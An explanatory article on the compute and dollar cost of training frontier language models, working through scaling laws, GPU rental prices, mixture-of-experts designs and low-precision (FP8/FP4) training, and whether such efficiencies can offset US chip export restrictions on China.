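# Compute efficiency, the cost of training frontier language models, and whether better algorithms can offset chip restrictions

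## What determines the cost of a training run

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their abilities from training, a long calculation in which thousands of specialised chips process trillions of words of text and adjust the model slightly after each batch. Training compute is the total arithmetic in that calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of training the models that used the most compute in their day has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2016, measured at cloud rental prices.

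The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which gives Chinese developers a strong reason to get more out of each chip. How far they can do so affects whether the limits achieve their purpose, so it has become a political question as well as an engineering one.

### Parameters, tokens and the stages of training

A model consists mostly of parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what text the model produces. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. Some models use only part of their parameters on any given piece of text. The cost of training depends on the number in use, called the active parameters. In a "dense" model, every parameter is always active.

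Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

Pre-training is the long first stage. The model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and after each batch an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved its predictions. The loss measures the error, and is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Post-training then turns this text predictor into something people can use. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well.

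A training run takes place on a training cluster, a set of chips joined by a fast network so that they can work on one model together. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes AI companies signing four- and five-year leases on clusters equivalent to 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips, and sometimes more.

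### Counting the arithmetic

One formula gives a good estimate of the arithmetic in pre-training:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP needed to train on one token, per active parameter. To predict a token, the model multiplies by each active parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. This is the forward pass. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as much arithmetic, or another 4 FLOP. "Training tokens" means tokens processed, so text run through the model twice counts twice. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to methods behind the research institute's database of AI models, uses the same rule and counts only active parameters in models that switch parameters on and off.

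A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, all active, and 15 trillion tokens of training text (something over 10 trillion words, at Kaplan's ratio) would take 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or 9e24 in the field's usual shorthand. That is about 1.3 million times Epoch AI's estimate of about 7e18 FLOP for the original 2017 transformer, the design from which today's language models descend.

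The formula has two weaknesses. First, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some measuring software counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single operation, which gives a figure half the usual size. Second, the formula omits part of the arithmetic in attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Kaplan and colleagues dropped this term because it was small for the 1,024-token passages they trained on, but it grows with passage length. On their accounting, a model whose internal vectors hold 8,000 numbers, trained on 128,000-token passages with ordinary attention, would do about 1.3 times as much arithmetic on the omitted term as on everything the formula counts.

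### What more compute buys

Loss falls as training compute rises, and it falls along a smooth curve that researchers can fit in advance on small models. That regularity is the scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the plain form:

loss = floor + A / C^α

Here C is compute, A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. The floor is the error that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without a floor and found a small exponent, about 0.05, across eight orders of magnitude of compute. At that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute. They noted that the curve has to flatten somewhere before zero. Developers therefore need large multiples of compute for modest gains, which is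 why a technique that halves the compute needed matters so much to them.

The law holds only if parameters and data grow in a sensible balance. A small model gains little from more text past a certain point, and a huge model trained on too little text is undertrained. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most new compute to increase model size, so that ten times the compute would train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded instead that each doubling of parameters should go with a doubling of tokens. They attributed much of the difference to Kaplan's team using the same training schedule for every model, regardless of how much data it was trained on, which made shorter runs perform worse than they could have.

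Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice directly, which gives stronger evidence than a fitted curve. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tests, including by more than 7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

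Their formula for the loss also shows where the balance comes from:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The Chinchilla scaling law models loss as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the floor that loss approaches as both grow. Training compute is 6 × N × D, so at a fixed compute budget, a model with more parameters must train on fewer tokens. Loss is lowest when a further 1% of parameters would reduce it as much as a further 1% of tokens. If α and β are equal, this happens at D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), whatever the compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through this derivation and reports that the measured exponents are close to equal. With α near 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A, the ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, the familiar rule. The formula is little more than a convenient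 summary. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that it often fits the data markedly worse than other methods and that it lacks theoretical support.

Developers now deliberately ignore the rule of 20 because it minimises only the cost of training. A company that serves a model to millions of users also pays for every token the model generates, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, at roughly 1,900 training tokens per parameter. The invented model has 150. Under the rule of 20, the same 9e24 FLOP would train a model with about 274 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens. That model should reach a lower loss, but it would need 2.7 times as much arithmetic for each token it generates.

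### From arithmetic to dollars

The second formula turns FLOP into money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use it in this form:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The part in brackets is the arithmetic one chip actually completes in an hour (3,600 seconds). Dividing the total FLOP by it gives the number of GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Chips are rented by the GPU-hour, which is becoming something like a commodity. On 1 December 2026, S&P Global Energy, whose Platts service has long published reference prices for power and gas, announced daily prices per GPU-hour for four Nvidia chips.

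A chip's peak speed is its theoretical maximum, and it depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each number. Arithmetic is faster with fewer bits. Nvidia's H800, a version of its H100 chip for the Chinese market, has a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit format.

Utilisation, the share of that peak which a training run achieves, is well below 100%. Processors are often idle while they wait for data from memory, because memory speeds have improved more slowly than processor speeds. Chips in a cluster also have to exchange partial results over the network, and some of the work does not divide neatly among them. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Among the older runs it lists, GPT-3 achieved about 25% and Google's LaMDA 56.5%. Denain and Wu assume only 15–35% for runs on the H800, which matches the H100's peak speed but has slower links between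 chips.

With 30% utilisation and a price of $2 per GPU-hour, the bill for the invented model is short enough to set out in full:

- 6 × 100 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens = 9e24 FLOP
- 9.89e14 × 0.30 × 3,600 ≈ 1.07e18 FLOP per GPU-hour
- 9e24 / 1.07e18 ≈ 8.4 million GPU-hours
- 8.4 million × $2 ≈ $17 million

A cluster of 10,000 chips would finish in about 35 days. This covers only pre-training and leaves out the earlier experiments.

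The $17 million estimate is uncertain because two of its inputs are. Denain and Wu give ranges of 15–35% for utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 for the price. The bill is about $11 million if both inputs take their favourable values and about $51 million if both take their unfavourable ones. An outsider who knows a model's exact size and training data could still be wrong about its cost by a factor of two or more in either direction.

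A FLOP count understates the cost of post-training. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which keeps chips less busy than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, so the figure is uncertain. If the invented model's reinforcement learning took a tenth as many FLOP as its pre-training, at 10% utilisation, it would use another 2.5 million GPU-hours and cost about $5 million, or 30% of the cost of pre-training.

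The price of a GPU-hour also changes. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, assumed $2 in the cost it published for its V3 model, and that was a fair market rate for some time. One-year contracts for the H100 cost $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones, though the two measures use different methods. Prices in China look lower. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* reports that a Beijing buyer offered 88,000 yuan a month for an H100 server in October 2026. If the server holds eight chips, that is about 15 yuan per GPU-hour, or a little over $2 at the 2025 exchange rate. However, this is a single bid, not a completed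 deal.

A chip with a higher hourly price doesn't necessarily make training more expensive, because it may also have a higher peak speed. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reported that Nvidia's newer B300 rented at $7.19 per GPU-hour in November 2026. The B300 also does more arithmetic per hour than older chips.

For a company that owns its chips instead of renting them, the cost of a run is the chips' loss of value over those weeks, plus electricity and the network that connects them. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* mainly estimates costs this way, adding 23% to the chip cost for networking, and treats rental prices as a simpler but less accurate check.

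### Where savings can come from

Each kind of efficiency technique changes a different factor in the cost of training. Mixture-of-experts designs split a model into many parallel sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them, which cuts the number of active parameters. Lower numerical precision raises the chips' peak speed, and better communication between chips raises their utilisation. The remaining techniques reduce the compute needed to reach a given quality: more efficient forms of attention, better optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the parameters), cleaner data, and distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model). The changes in the last column are arbitrary and only illustrate the size of the effect.

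| Factor | Invented model | What changes it | Bill after a sample change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100 billion | Mixture-of-experts | 50 billion: $8.4 million |
| Peak speed | 9.89e14 FLOP per second | Lower precision | 1.5 times as fast: $11.2 million |
| Utilisation | 30% | Communication between chips | 45%: $11.2 million |
| Compute for a given quality | 9e24 FLOP | Attention, optimisers, data, distillation | 6e24 FLOP: $11.2 million |
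| Price per GPU-hour | $2 | The rental market | $2.74: $23.1 million |

Because the factors multiply, the savings do too. The sample changes to active parameters, peak speed and utilisation would together cut the cost by a factor of 4.5, to less than $4 million, without any single major invention. In practice the gains overlap. If the network is already the bottleneck, a higher peak speed brings little, because the chips finish their arithmetic sooner and sit idle for longer, which lowers utilisation. Halving the active parameters halves the cost only if the model is still as good, and the only way to find out is to train it.

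## Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models are the main way developers cut the number of active parameters without making the model much worse. Training compute depends on active rather than total parameters, so the headline size of a "trillion-parameter" model is a poor guide to its training cost.

### One layer, step by step

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each token moves through the stack as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer updates that vector twice, first through attention and then through a feed-forward network, which processes each token on its own. In a dense model, the feed-forward networks usually hold most of the parameters, and every token passes through all of them.

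An MoE layer replaces the feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small router that selects a few of them for each token:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector, u, by a learned vector for each expert, e_i, and squeezes the result into the range 0 to 1. Each expert now has a score, s_i = σ(u · e_i).
2. The layer keeps the K experts with the highest scores. The others do no work on this token.
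3. It divides each kept score by the sum of the kept scores, which gives weights g_i that add up to 1.
4. Each chosen expert processes the token. The layer multiplies each output by its weight and adds the results to the original vector.

In one line:

output = u + Σ g_i × expert_i(u), summed over the K chosen experts

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for a model from the American company Arcee AI, adding a "shared" expert that processes every token regardless of its score.

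Suppose a layer has four experts, K is 2, and the scores for some token are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two experts run, with weights 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. The next token may go to the other two.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions of Instella-MoE, a small open model trained on AMD chips. Its vectors hold 2,048 numbers, and each expert consists of three tables of 2,048 × 1,408 parameters, or 8.65 million parameters per expert. Each MoE layer has 64 ordinary experts, of which 6 run for each token, and 2 shared experts that always run.

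| | Stored | Used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in one layer | 66 | 8 |
| Parameters in those experts | 571 million | 69 million |
| Across the 26 MoE layers | 14.8 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Attention and everything else | about 1 billion | about 1 billion |
| Whole model | 16 billion | 2.8 billion |

Training this model takes about 17% as much arithmetic per token as training a dense model with 16 billion parameters. Extra experts add almost no arithmetic, because only the router's list of scores gets longer. The South Korean developers of A.X K2 used this to enlarge its predecessor, raising the number of experts per layer from 192 to 256 while keeping the active parameters at 33 billion (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026).

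### Many small experts

For the same amount of arithmetic, a mixture-of-experts layer can run a few large experts or many small ones, and small ones allow more combinations. Choosing 2 experts out of 8 gives 28 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 out of 32 takes the same arithmetic but gives about 10.5 million possible sets, so the layer can tailor its processing to each token much more precisely.

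Splitting experts into smaller ones stops helping at some point. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Ant Group's Ling team, raised the number of experts from 64 to 512 while shrinking each one to keep the amount of arithmetic constant. The loss fell and then rose again, with its minimum where an expert's inner width was about a sixth of the length of the token's vector. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) had found the best result at about half that length in one of its comparisons, because with smaller experts the routing overhead outweighed the gain. In later tests on models with up to 17 billion active parameters, reported in *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters* (2025), finer experts again did better than the standard size, especially in longer training runs. Some developers still choose larger experts to get more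 tokens per second from their chips, as Sirovatka and colleagues did for Trinity Large.

Shared experts store knowledge that every token needs, so the other experts don't each have to learn it. Tian and colleagues replaced ordinary experts with shared ones in steps, raising the shared fraction of active experts from zero to 83%. Models with a few shared experts usually did better than models with none, but performance fell again when many were shared. They recommend a single shared expert for large training runs.

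Microsoft AI found that whether shared experts help depends on the rest of the model. *MAI-Thinking-1*, its report on the reasoning model of that name, scores each design by how much compute a baseline would need to match its loss, so a score above 1 beats the baseline. The baseline alternates MoE layers with dense ones. A design with MoE in every layer scored 0.94 without a shared expert and 1.03 with one. In the alternating design, shared experts brought little or no benefit, presumably because the dense layers already process every token.

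### Keeping every expert in use

Without a way to balance the load, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that starts slightly better receives more tokens, learns more from them and so receives still more, while the rarely used experts take up memory and learn little. Uneven loads also waste time, because developers spread the experts over many chips and the layer cannot finish until the busiest chip does.

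The older remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty that the developers add to the prediction error during training. A common form is:

penalty = α × Σ f_i × P_i

Here f_i is the expert's share of the tokens relative to an equal share, P_i is its average score, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Training then lowers the scores of experts that receive too many tokens. But the penalty can conflict with the model's main objective by steering a token away from the expert that would predict best.

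DeepSeek's auxiliary-loss-free method, used in DeepSeek-V3, balances load across experts without changing the training objective. The layer adds a bias, b_i, to each expert's score when it selects the top K experts, but not when it computes their weights. After each training step, the bias rises by a fixed amount if the expert received fewer tokens than average and falls by the same amount if it received more.

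In the four-expert example, suppose overuse has lowered the second expert's bias to −0.2 and underuse has raised the third's to +0.2. The adjusted scores are 0.9, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, so the first and third experts now run. Their weights still come from the original scores, which give 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 and 0.3/1.2 = 0.25. Liu and colleagues change each bias by 0.001 per training step, so a bias takes at least 200 steps to move that far.

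DeepSeek (2026), in its report on DeepSeek-V4, keeps this method and adds a slight penalty on imbalance within any single sequence of text. The report describes three other changes to routing since V3:

- The function that computes the scores is now the square root of a softplus, which keeps growing where the old one levelled off at 1.
- A token's experts may sit on any number of servers. V3 had capped that number to limit traffic, and DeepSeek redesigned how it spreads the work over its chips to keep training efficient without the cap.
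- The first few layers, which were dense in V3, are now MoE layers with hash routing. A fixed function of the token's identity picks the experts, so there is no learned router to collapse.

The bias method adjusts each bias in steps of a fixed size, so a bias that is nearly right keeps overshooting. When the first runs of Trinity Large became unstable, Sirovatka and colleagues suspected this overshooting and replaced the fixed step with one that shrinks as the load evens out. The final run was stable, but they had made other fixes too, so it's unclear how much the shrinking step helped.

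Microsoft AI's results suggest that how developers count the load matters more than whether they use a penalty or a bias. The two methods performed about equally well as long as Microsoft counted tokens across all the chips working on a batch. The team also warns that test results can change if full experts drop even a few tokens, and it chose an implementation that drops none.

### How much compute it saves

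The ratio of total to active parameters overstates how much compute an MoE model saves, because a dense model of equal quality would have far fewer parameters than the MoE model has in total. Tian and colleagues therefore measure "efficiency leverage", the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the MoE model needs. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, varied one design choice at a time, and chose the training settings separately for each compute budget.

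The share of experts that run, which they call the activation ratio, mattered most. With arithmetic per token held constant, the loss fell every time they added experts, down to a ratio of 0.8%. The saving also grew with the compute budget. With their fitted constants filled in for a budget of 1e22 FLOP and experts of the best size, their law comes to roughly:

saving ≈ (activation ratio + 0.016)^−0.65

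That gives a factor of about 4 when 10% of the experts run and about 7 when 3.1% do. The 0.016 makes the returns diminish, so halving the share from 3.1% to 1.55% raises the factor only to about 9.4.

They then tested the prediction on a pilot model. Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.855 billion are active, and the dense model they compared it with has 6.1 billion. Both trained on the same trillion tokens. The dense model learned faster at first, but their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the MoE model averaged 45.5 across the team's benchmarks against 44.0. The MoE model used less than a seventh of the dense model's compute. The gaps on some individual benchmarks were much larger, with the MoE model scoring 16 points higher on one coding test and 12 points lower on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks.

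The pilot's ratio of 7.15 would reduce the hypothetical model in the cost calculation from 100 billion active parameters to 14 billion, and its cost from $17 million to about $2.4 million. At the pilot's proportions, the model would store about 290 billion parameters. This is close to the size of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active.

The $2.4 million estimate is uncertain. The Ling team was testing its own design at small scale, and the invented model needs about 250 times the compute of the team's dense comparison model. Under the fitted law, the saving grows with scale, so a factor of 7 could be too low, but no run in the study comes near that size. Less sparse models also save less. Tian and colleagues cite DeepSeekMoE, an early DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters and 2.8 billion active, which performed about as well as a dense model with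 7 billion. A saving of that size, a factor of 2.5, would put the cost at $6.7 million.

In 2022 Clark and colleagues were more pessimistic, concluding that MoE models lose their advantage beyond a certain scale. Tian and colleagues attribute that result to the experiment's design, which gave every model the same amount of text. An MoE model does best with fewer active parameters and more text than a dense model (about 1.8 times as many tokens at 1e22 FLOP, by their fits), so a fixed dataset leaves it undertrained. This explanation is persuasive because other teams that varied the amount of text also found that sparser designs keep their advantage. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, fitted 446 experiments and found that the best share of active parameters falls as models grow. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports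 that sparser models reach a lower loss at every budget of model FLOP.

Each further increase in the number of experts still brings a smaller gain. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites another 2022 result, that the benefit drops sharply beyond 256 experts. Microsoft AI found a gentler decline. Doubling from 256 to 512 experts improved efficiency by about 19%, and doubling again to 1,024 added about 14%, for a total gain of about 35%. Microsoft chose 512 to balance quality against the speed of training and serving.

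*LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reduces the arithmetic inside each expert by compressing each token's vector to a quarter of its length before it reaches the experts and expanding the result afterwards. Each expert shrinks to about a quarter of its size, which frees enough parameters for four times as many experts. In a test with about 95 billion total parameters and 300 billion training tokens, this cut the active parameters from 8.47 billion to 5.62 billion. The compressed model scored 34.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, against 29.3 for the standard design, and lost less than a point in mathematics and in commonsense reasoning. Without the extra experts, the compressed model was clearly worse.

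Those figures come from Nvidia's own researchers, but other developers have adopted the idea. Microsoft uses it in MAI-Thinking-1, compressing by about half, and Moonshot AI uses it in Kimi K3.

### What the FLOP count leaves out

An MoE model has to keep every expert in memory, because any token may use any of them. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) notes that the base versions store all their weights in 8 bits, or one byte. At that precision, the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro take up 1.6 terabytes, which fills 20 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each and leaves no room for anything else. A dense model with 49 billion parameters, the number V4-Pro uses per token, would fit on one chip at 8 bits. The versions for users store the experts in 4 bits.

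That comparison is a little unfair, since such a dense model would also be much weaker. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) ran more than 280 experiments for *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* and found that, contrary to the usual view, an MoE model can use limited memory more efficiently than a dense one. Their largest model had 5 billion total parameters, so applying this result to trillion-parameter models requires extrapolation.

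Communication between chips is a problem as well as memory. Since the experts sit on different chips, each MoE layer has to send every token's vector to the chips that hold its chosen experts and then bring the results back. Elango and colleagues estimated that when Qwen3-235B-A22B, an MoE model from Alibaba, runs on 64 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, this takes about nine times as long as the experts' own arithmetic. The estimate is for serving the model with very fast 4-bit arithmetic. By the same formula, the gap is smaller in training, where arithmetic is slower, but communication still takes longer.

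Scaling-law studies mostly count FLOP and miss this overhead, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge. Microsoft AI measured both FLOP and training time. Its MoE-in-every-layer design scored 1.03 by FLOP but 0.82 by training time, meaning that the alternating design would reach the same loss in 82% of the time. If a switch to MoE halved the invented model's utilisation from 30% to 15%, the bottom of the range that Denain and Wu assume, the bill would double from $2.4 million to $4.7 million. Developers can recover some of this loss with better networking. Liu and colleagues, for instance, raised training throughput by 12.7% by overlapping the network traffic with other work.

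### Who uses the design

American developers use MoE as readily as Chinese developers do. The table lists parameters in billions, and the last column is the ratio of total to active parameters.

| Model | Developer | Total | Active | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | 671 | 37 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, China | 1,600 | 49 | 33 |
| Kimi K3, one MoE layer | Moonshot AI, China | 29.8 | 0.72 | 41 |
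| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft, US | 962 | 34.7 | 28 |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI, US | 400 | 13 | 31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI, US | 20.9 | 3.6 | 6 |

The Kimi K3 row covers a single layer. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a study of how to run the model faster, gives the dimensions used to calculate it. Each layer has 896 ordinary experts, of which 16 run per token, and 2 shared ones. The ratio for the whole model must be lower than 41, because attention runs on every token. The OpenAI figures come from *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026).

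Microsoft trained its model on about 8,000 GB200 chips, which US rules keep out of China, so a shortage of advanced chips can't be the only reason to choose an MoE design. DeepSeek's models have also become sparser. V4-Pro stores 2.4 times as many parameters as V3 but uses only 1.3 times as many per token. MoE has made Chinese models much cheaper to train than dense models of the same quality, but American developers make the same saving, so MoE alone does little to offset the American advantage in chips.

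## Training with lower-precision numbers

Halving the bits used to represent each number roughly doubles a chip's peak speed but adds rounding error. Most of the engineering in low-precision training aims to keep that error out of the calculations it would harm most.

### How a chip stores a number

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign. The exponent bits hold a power of two, which sets the number's rough size, and the mantissa bits place it between that power of two and the next:

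value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^exponent

More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give finer steps. For example, 2.7 is 1.35 × 2¹. All the formats below store its sign and exponent exactly but round the 0.35. BF16 rounds it to the nearest 1/128, FP8 to the nearest 1/8 and FP4 to the nearest 1/2.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | 2.7 becomes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
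| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.7000000 | negligible |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.703125 | 0.1% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 2.75 | 1.9% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 11% |

BF16 has the same range as FP32 but less precision, while FP8 and FP4 have less of both. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. The labels in brackets give the number of exponent and mantissa bits. Another version of FP8, E5M2, has one fewer mantissa bit and one more exponent bit, which gives it more range.

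### One training step in mixed precision

Mixed-precision training does most of the arithmetic in a few bits and keeps a few sensitive quantities in many. Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication in linear layers, which multiply each token's vector by a table of parameters, or weights. With FP8, a training step goes like this:

1. The optimiser holds a master copy of the weights in FP32, and the software makes a rounded FP8 copy for the calculation.
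2. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies the FP8 weights by FP8 activations, the intermediate vectors that each token produces. It adds up the products in higher precision and outputs the result in BF16 or FP32.
3. The backward pass does two more FP8 multiplications. One passes the error signal, or gradient, down to the layer below. The other combines the gradient with the stored activations to work out how each weight should change.
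4. The optimiser applies that change to the FP32 master copy.

The master copy matters because a single update is usually far smaller than the gap between neighbouring FP8 values. The next FP8 value above 1 is 1.125, so a weight of 1 stored only in FP8 would round back to 1 after every update of 0.001. In the FP32 master copy, the updates add up. After 63 of them the master weight is 1.063, which is closer to 1.125 than to 1, so the FP8 copy rounds to 1.125.

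Scaling factors help compensate for the narrow range of low-precision formats. Before rounding, the software multiplies a block of numbers by a factor that brings the largest of them to the format's maximum, and it stores the factor so the chip can undo the scaling later. Suppose an FP4 block holds 0.02, 0.05, −0.11 and 0.30. The factor is 20, the scaled values round to 0.5, 1, −2 and 6, and scaling back gives 0.025, 0.05, −0.10 and 0.30. If the block also held the number 30, the factor would be 0.2 and the other four values would all round to zero. With smaller blocks, each outlier affects fewer values, but there are more factors to store and apply.

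### DeepSeek-V3's FP8 scheme

Nvidia's software had supported FP8 training for some time, but no open-source large model had used it before DeepSeek-V3, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025) calls V3 the first successful use of FP8 training at industrial scale.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes running all three matrix multiplications in FP8. Each group of 128 numbers in a token's activation vector shares one scaling factor, as does each 128 × 128 block of weights. Earlier schemes used E5M2 for the backward pass because gradients vary widely in size. These small blocks let DeepSeek use the more accurate E4M3 throughout.

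When the H800 chip adds up FP8 products, its matrix units keep only about 14 bits of the running total. In DeepSeek's test on random matrices, with 4,096 products in each sum, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial sums to the chip's general-purpose cores after every 128 products and finished the addition there in FP32.

Several parts of the model stay in BF16 or FP32: the table that turns tokens into vectors, the output layer that predicts the next token, the routers of the MoE layers, the normalisation steps and the attention operators. The master weights and weight gradients stay in FP32, while the optimiser's running averages are in BF16.

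DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 on two earlier MoE designs, one with about 16 billion total parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and the other with about 230 billion trained on roughly 0.9 trillion. The relative difference in loss stayed below 0.25% in both. In the scaling law that Kaplan's team fitted, loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a 0.25% higher loss is equivalent to losing about 5% of the compute. This estimate is rough and probably too low for large models, because the law assumes that loss can keep falling toward zero.

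However, DeepSeek reports no BF16 version of V3 itself, which trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, 11 times as many as the longer of the two tests. The scheme is also sensitive to details. When DeepSeek scaled the activation gradients in 128 × 128 blocks, as it did the weights, the 16-billion-parameter model diverged after around 300 billion tokens. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that new FP8 schemes need rigorous testing to show that they are equivalent to BF16, since a scheme may work only with the designs and settings its developers tried.

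### What FP8 saves

FP8 arithmetic is theoretically twice as fast as BF16 on the H800, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, so the chip's peak rises from 9.89e14 to about 1.98e15 FLOP per second. If utilisation stayed at 30%, the hypothetical model would take 4.2 million GPU-hours to train instead of 8.4 million, and the cost would fall from about $17 million to about $8.4 million.

Utilisation rarely stays the same, because the chip still has to wait for memory and the network. If the chip spends half of each BF16 step on matrix multiplication and half waiting, doubling the multiplication speed shortens the step by only 25%. The bill is then about $13 million, and utilisation, measured against the higher peak, falls to 20%.

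Converting between formats also uses up some of the time saved. On the H800, the software reads BF16 activations from memory, rounds them, writes them back as FP8 and then reads them again for multiplication. Moving partial sums between the two kinds of core takes time as well. Operations that stay in BF16 don't speed up.

FP8 reduces some of the time chips spend waiting for data. DeepSeek-V3 sends token vectors to their experts in FP8, which halves that part of the traffic compared with BF16, though the results come back in BF16. It also stores activations for the backward pass in FP8, which saves a lot of memory.

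### How few bits are worth using

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models at 3 to 16 bits to find the cheapest precision for a given loss. They found that lower precision acts like a smaller model:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

N is the actual number of parameters, P is the number of bits, and γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The formula has a cube because rounding the weights, rounding the activations and rounding the attention values each reduce the effective number of parameters. If γ is 4, for example, a 100-billion-parameter model performs like one with 95 billion at 16 bits, 65 billion at 8 bits and 25 billion at 4 bits.

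"Scaling Laws for Precision" assumes that the compute needed for arithmetic is proportional to the number of bits, so lower precision leaves room for more parameters or more training text. Under that assumption, the best trade-off was 7 to 8 bits, whatever the compute budget. Going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large. If a developer fixes the model's size in advance, however, the best precision rises slowly with the amount of training text.

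These results supported the move to FP8 and cast doubt on FP4, but they came from models of at most 1.7 billion parameters trained on at most 26 billion tokens. The team also fitted its law to integer formats, whose values are evenly spaced, and rounded numbers only in the forward pass. It acknowledged that halving the precision usually gives less than twice the speed.

*Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), from Tencent's Hunyuan team and several universities, found that this law fits very low-bit floating-point formats poorly. The team trained 366 models and replaced the single bit count with separate terms. Its formula adds this penalty to the usual loss:

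penalty = (D^β / N^α) × log₂ B / (γ × (E + 0.5)^δ × (M + 0.5)^ν)

Here D is the number of training tokens, B is the number of values that share a scaling factor, and E and M are the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. The Greek letters are fitted constants. Exponent bits mattered slightly more than mantissa bits. By this formula, shrinking blocks from 128 values to 16 cuts the penalty by 43%. The team estimated that the most cost-effective precision lies between 4 and 8 bits, which is more favourable to FP4 than Kumar's result. But it rounded only the weights and the activations used to compute the weight gradients, which were the inputs least sensitive to rounding. The estimate may therefore be optimistic for training that rounds everything.

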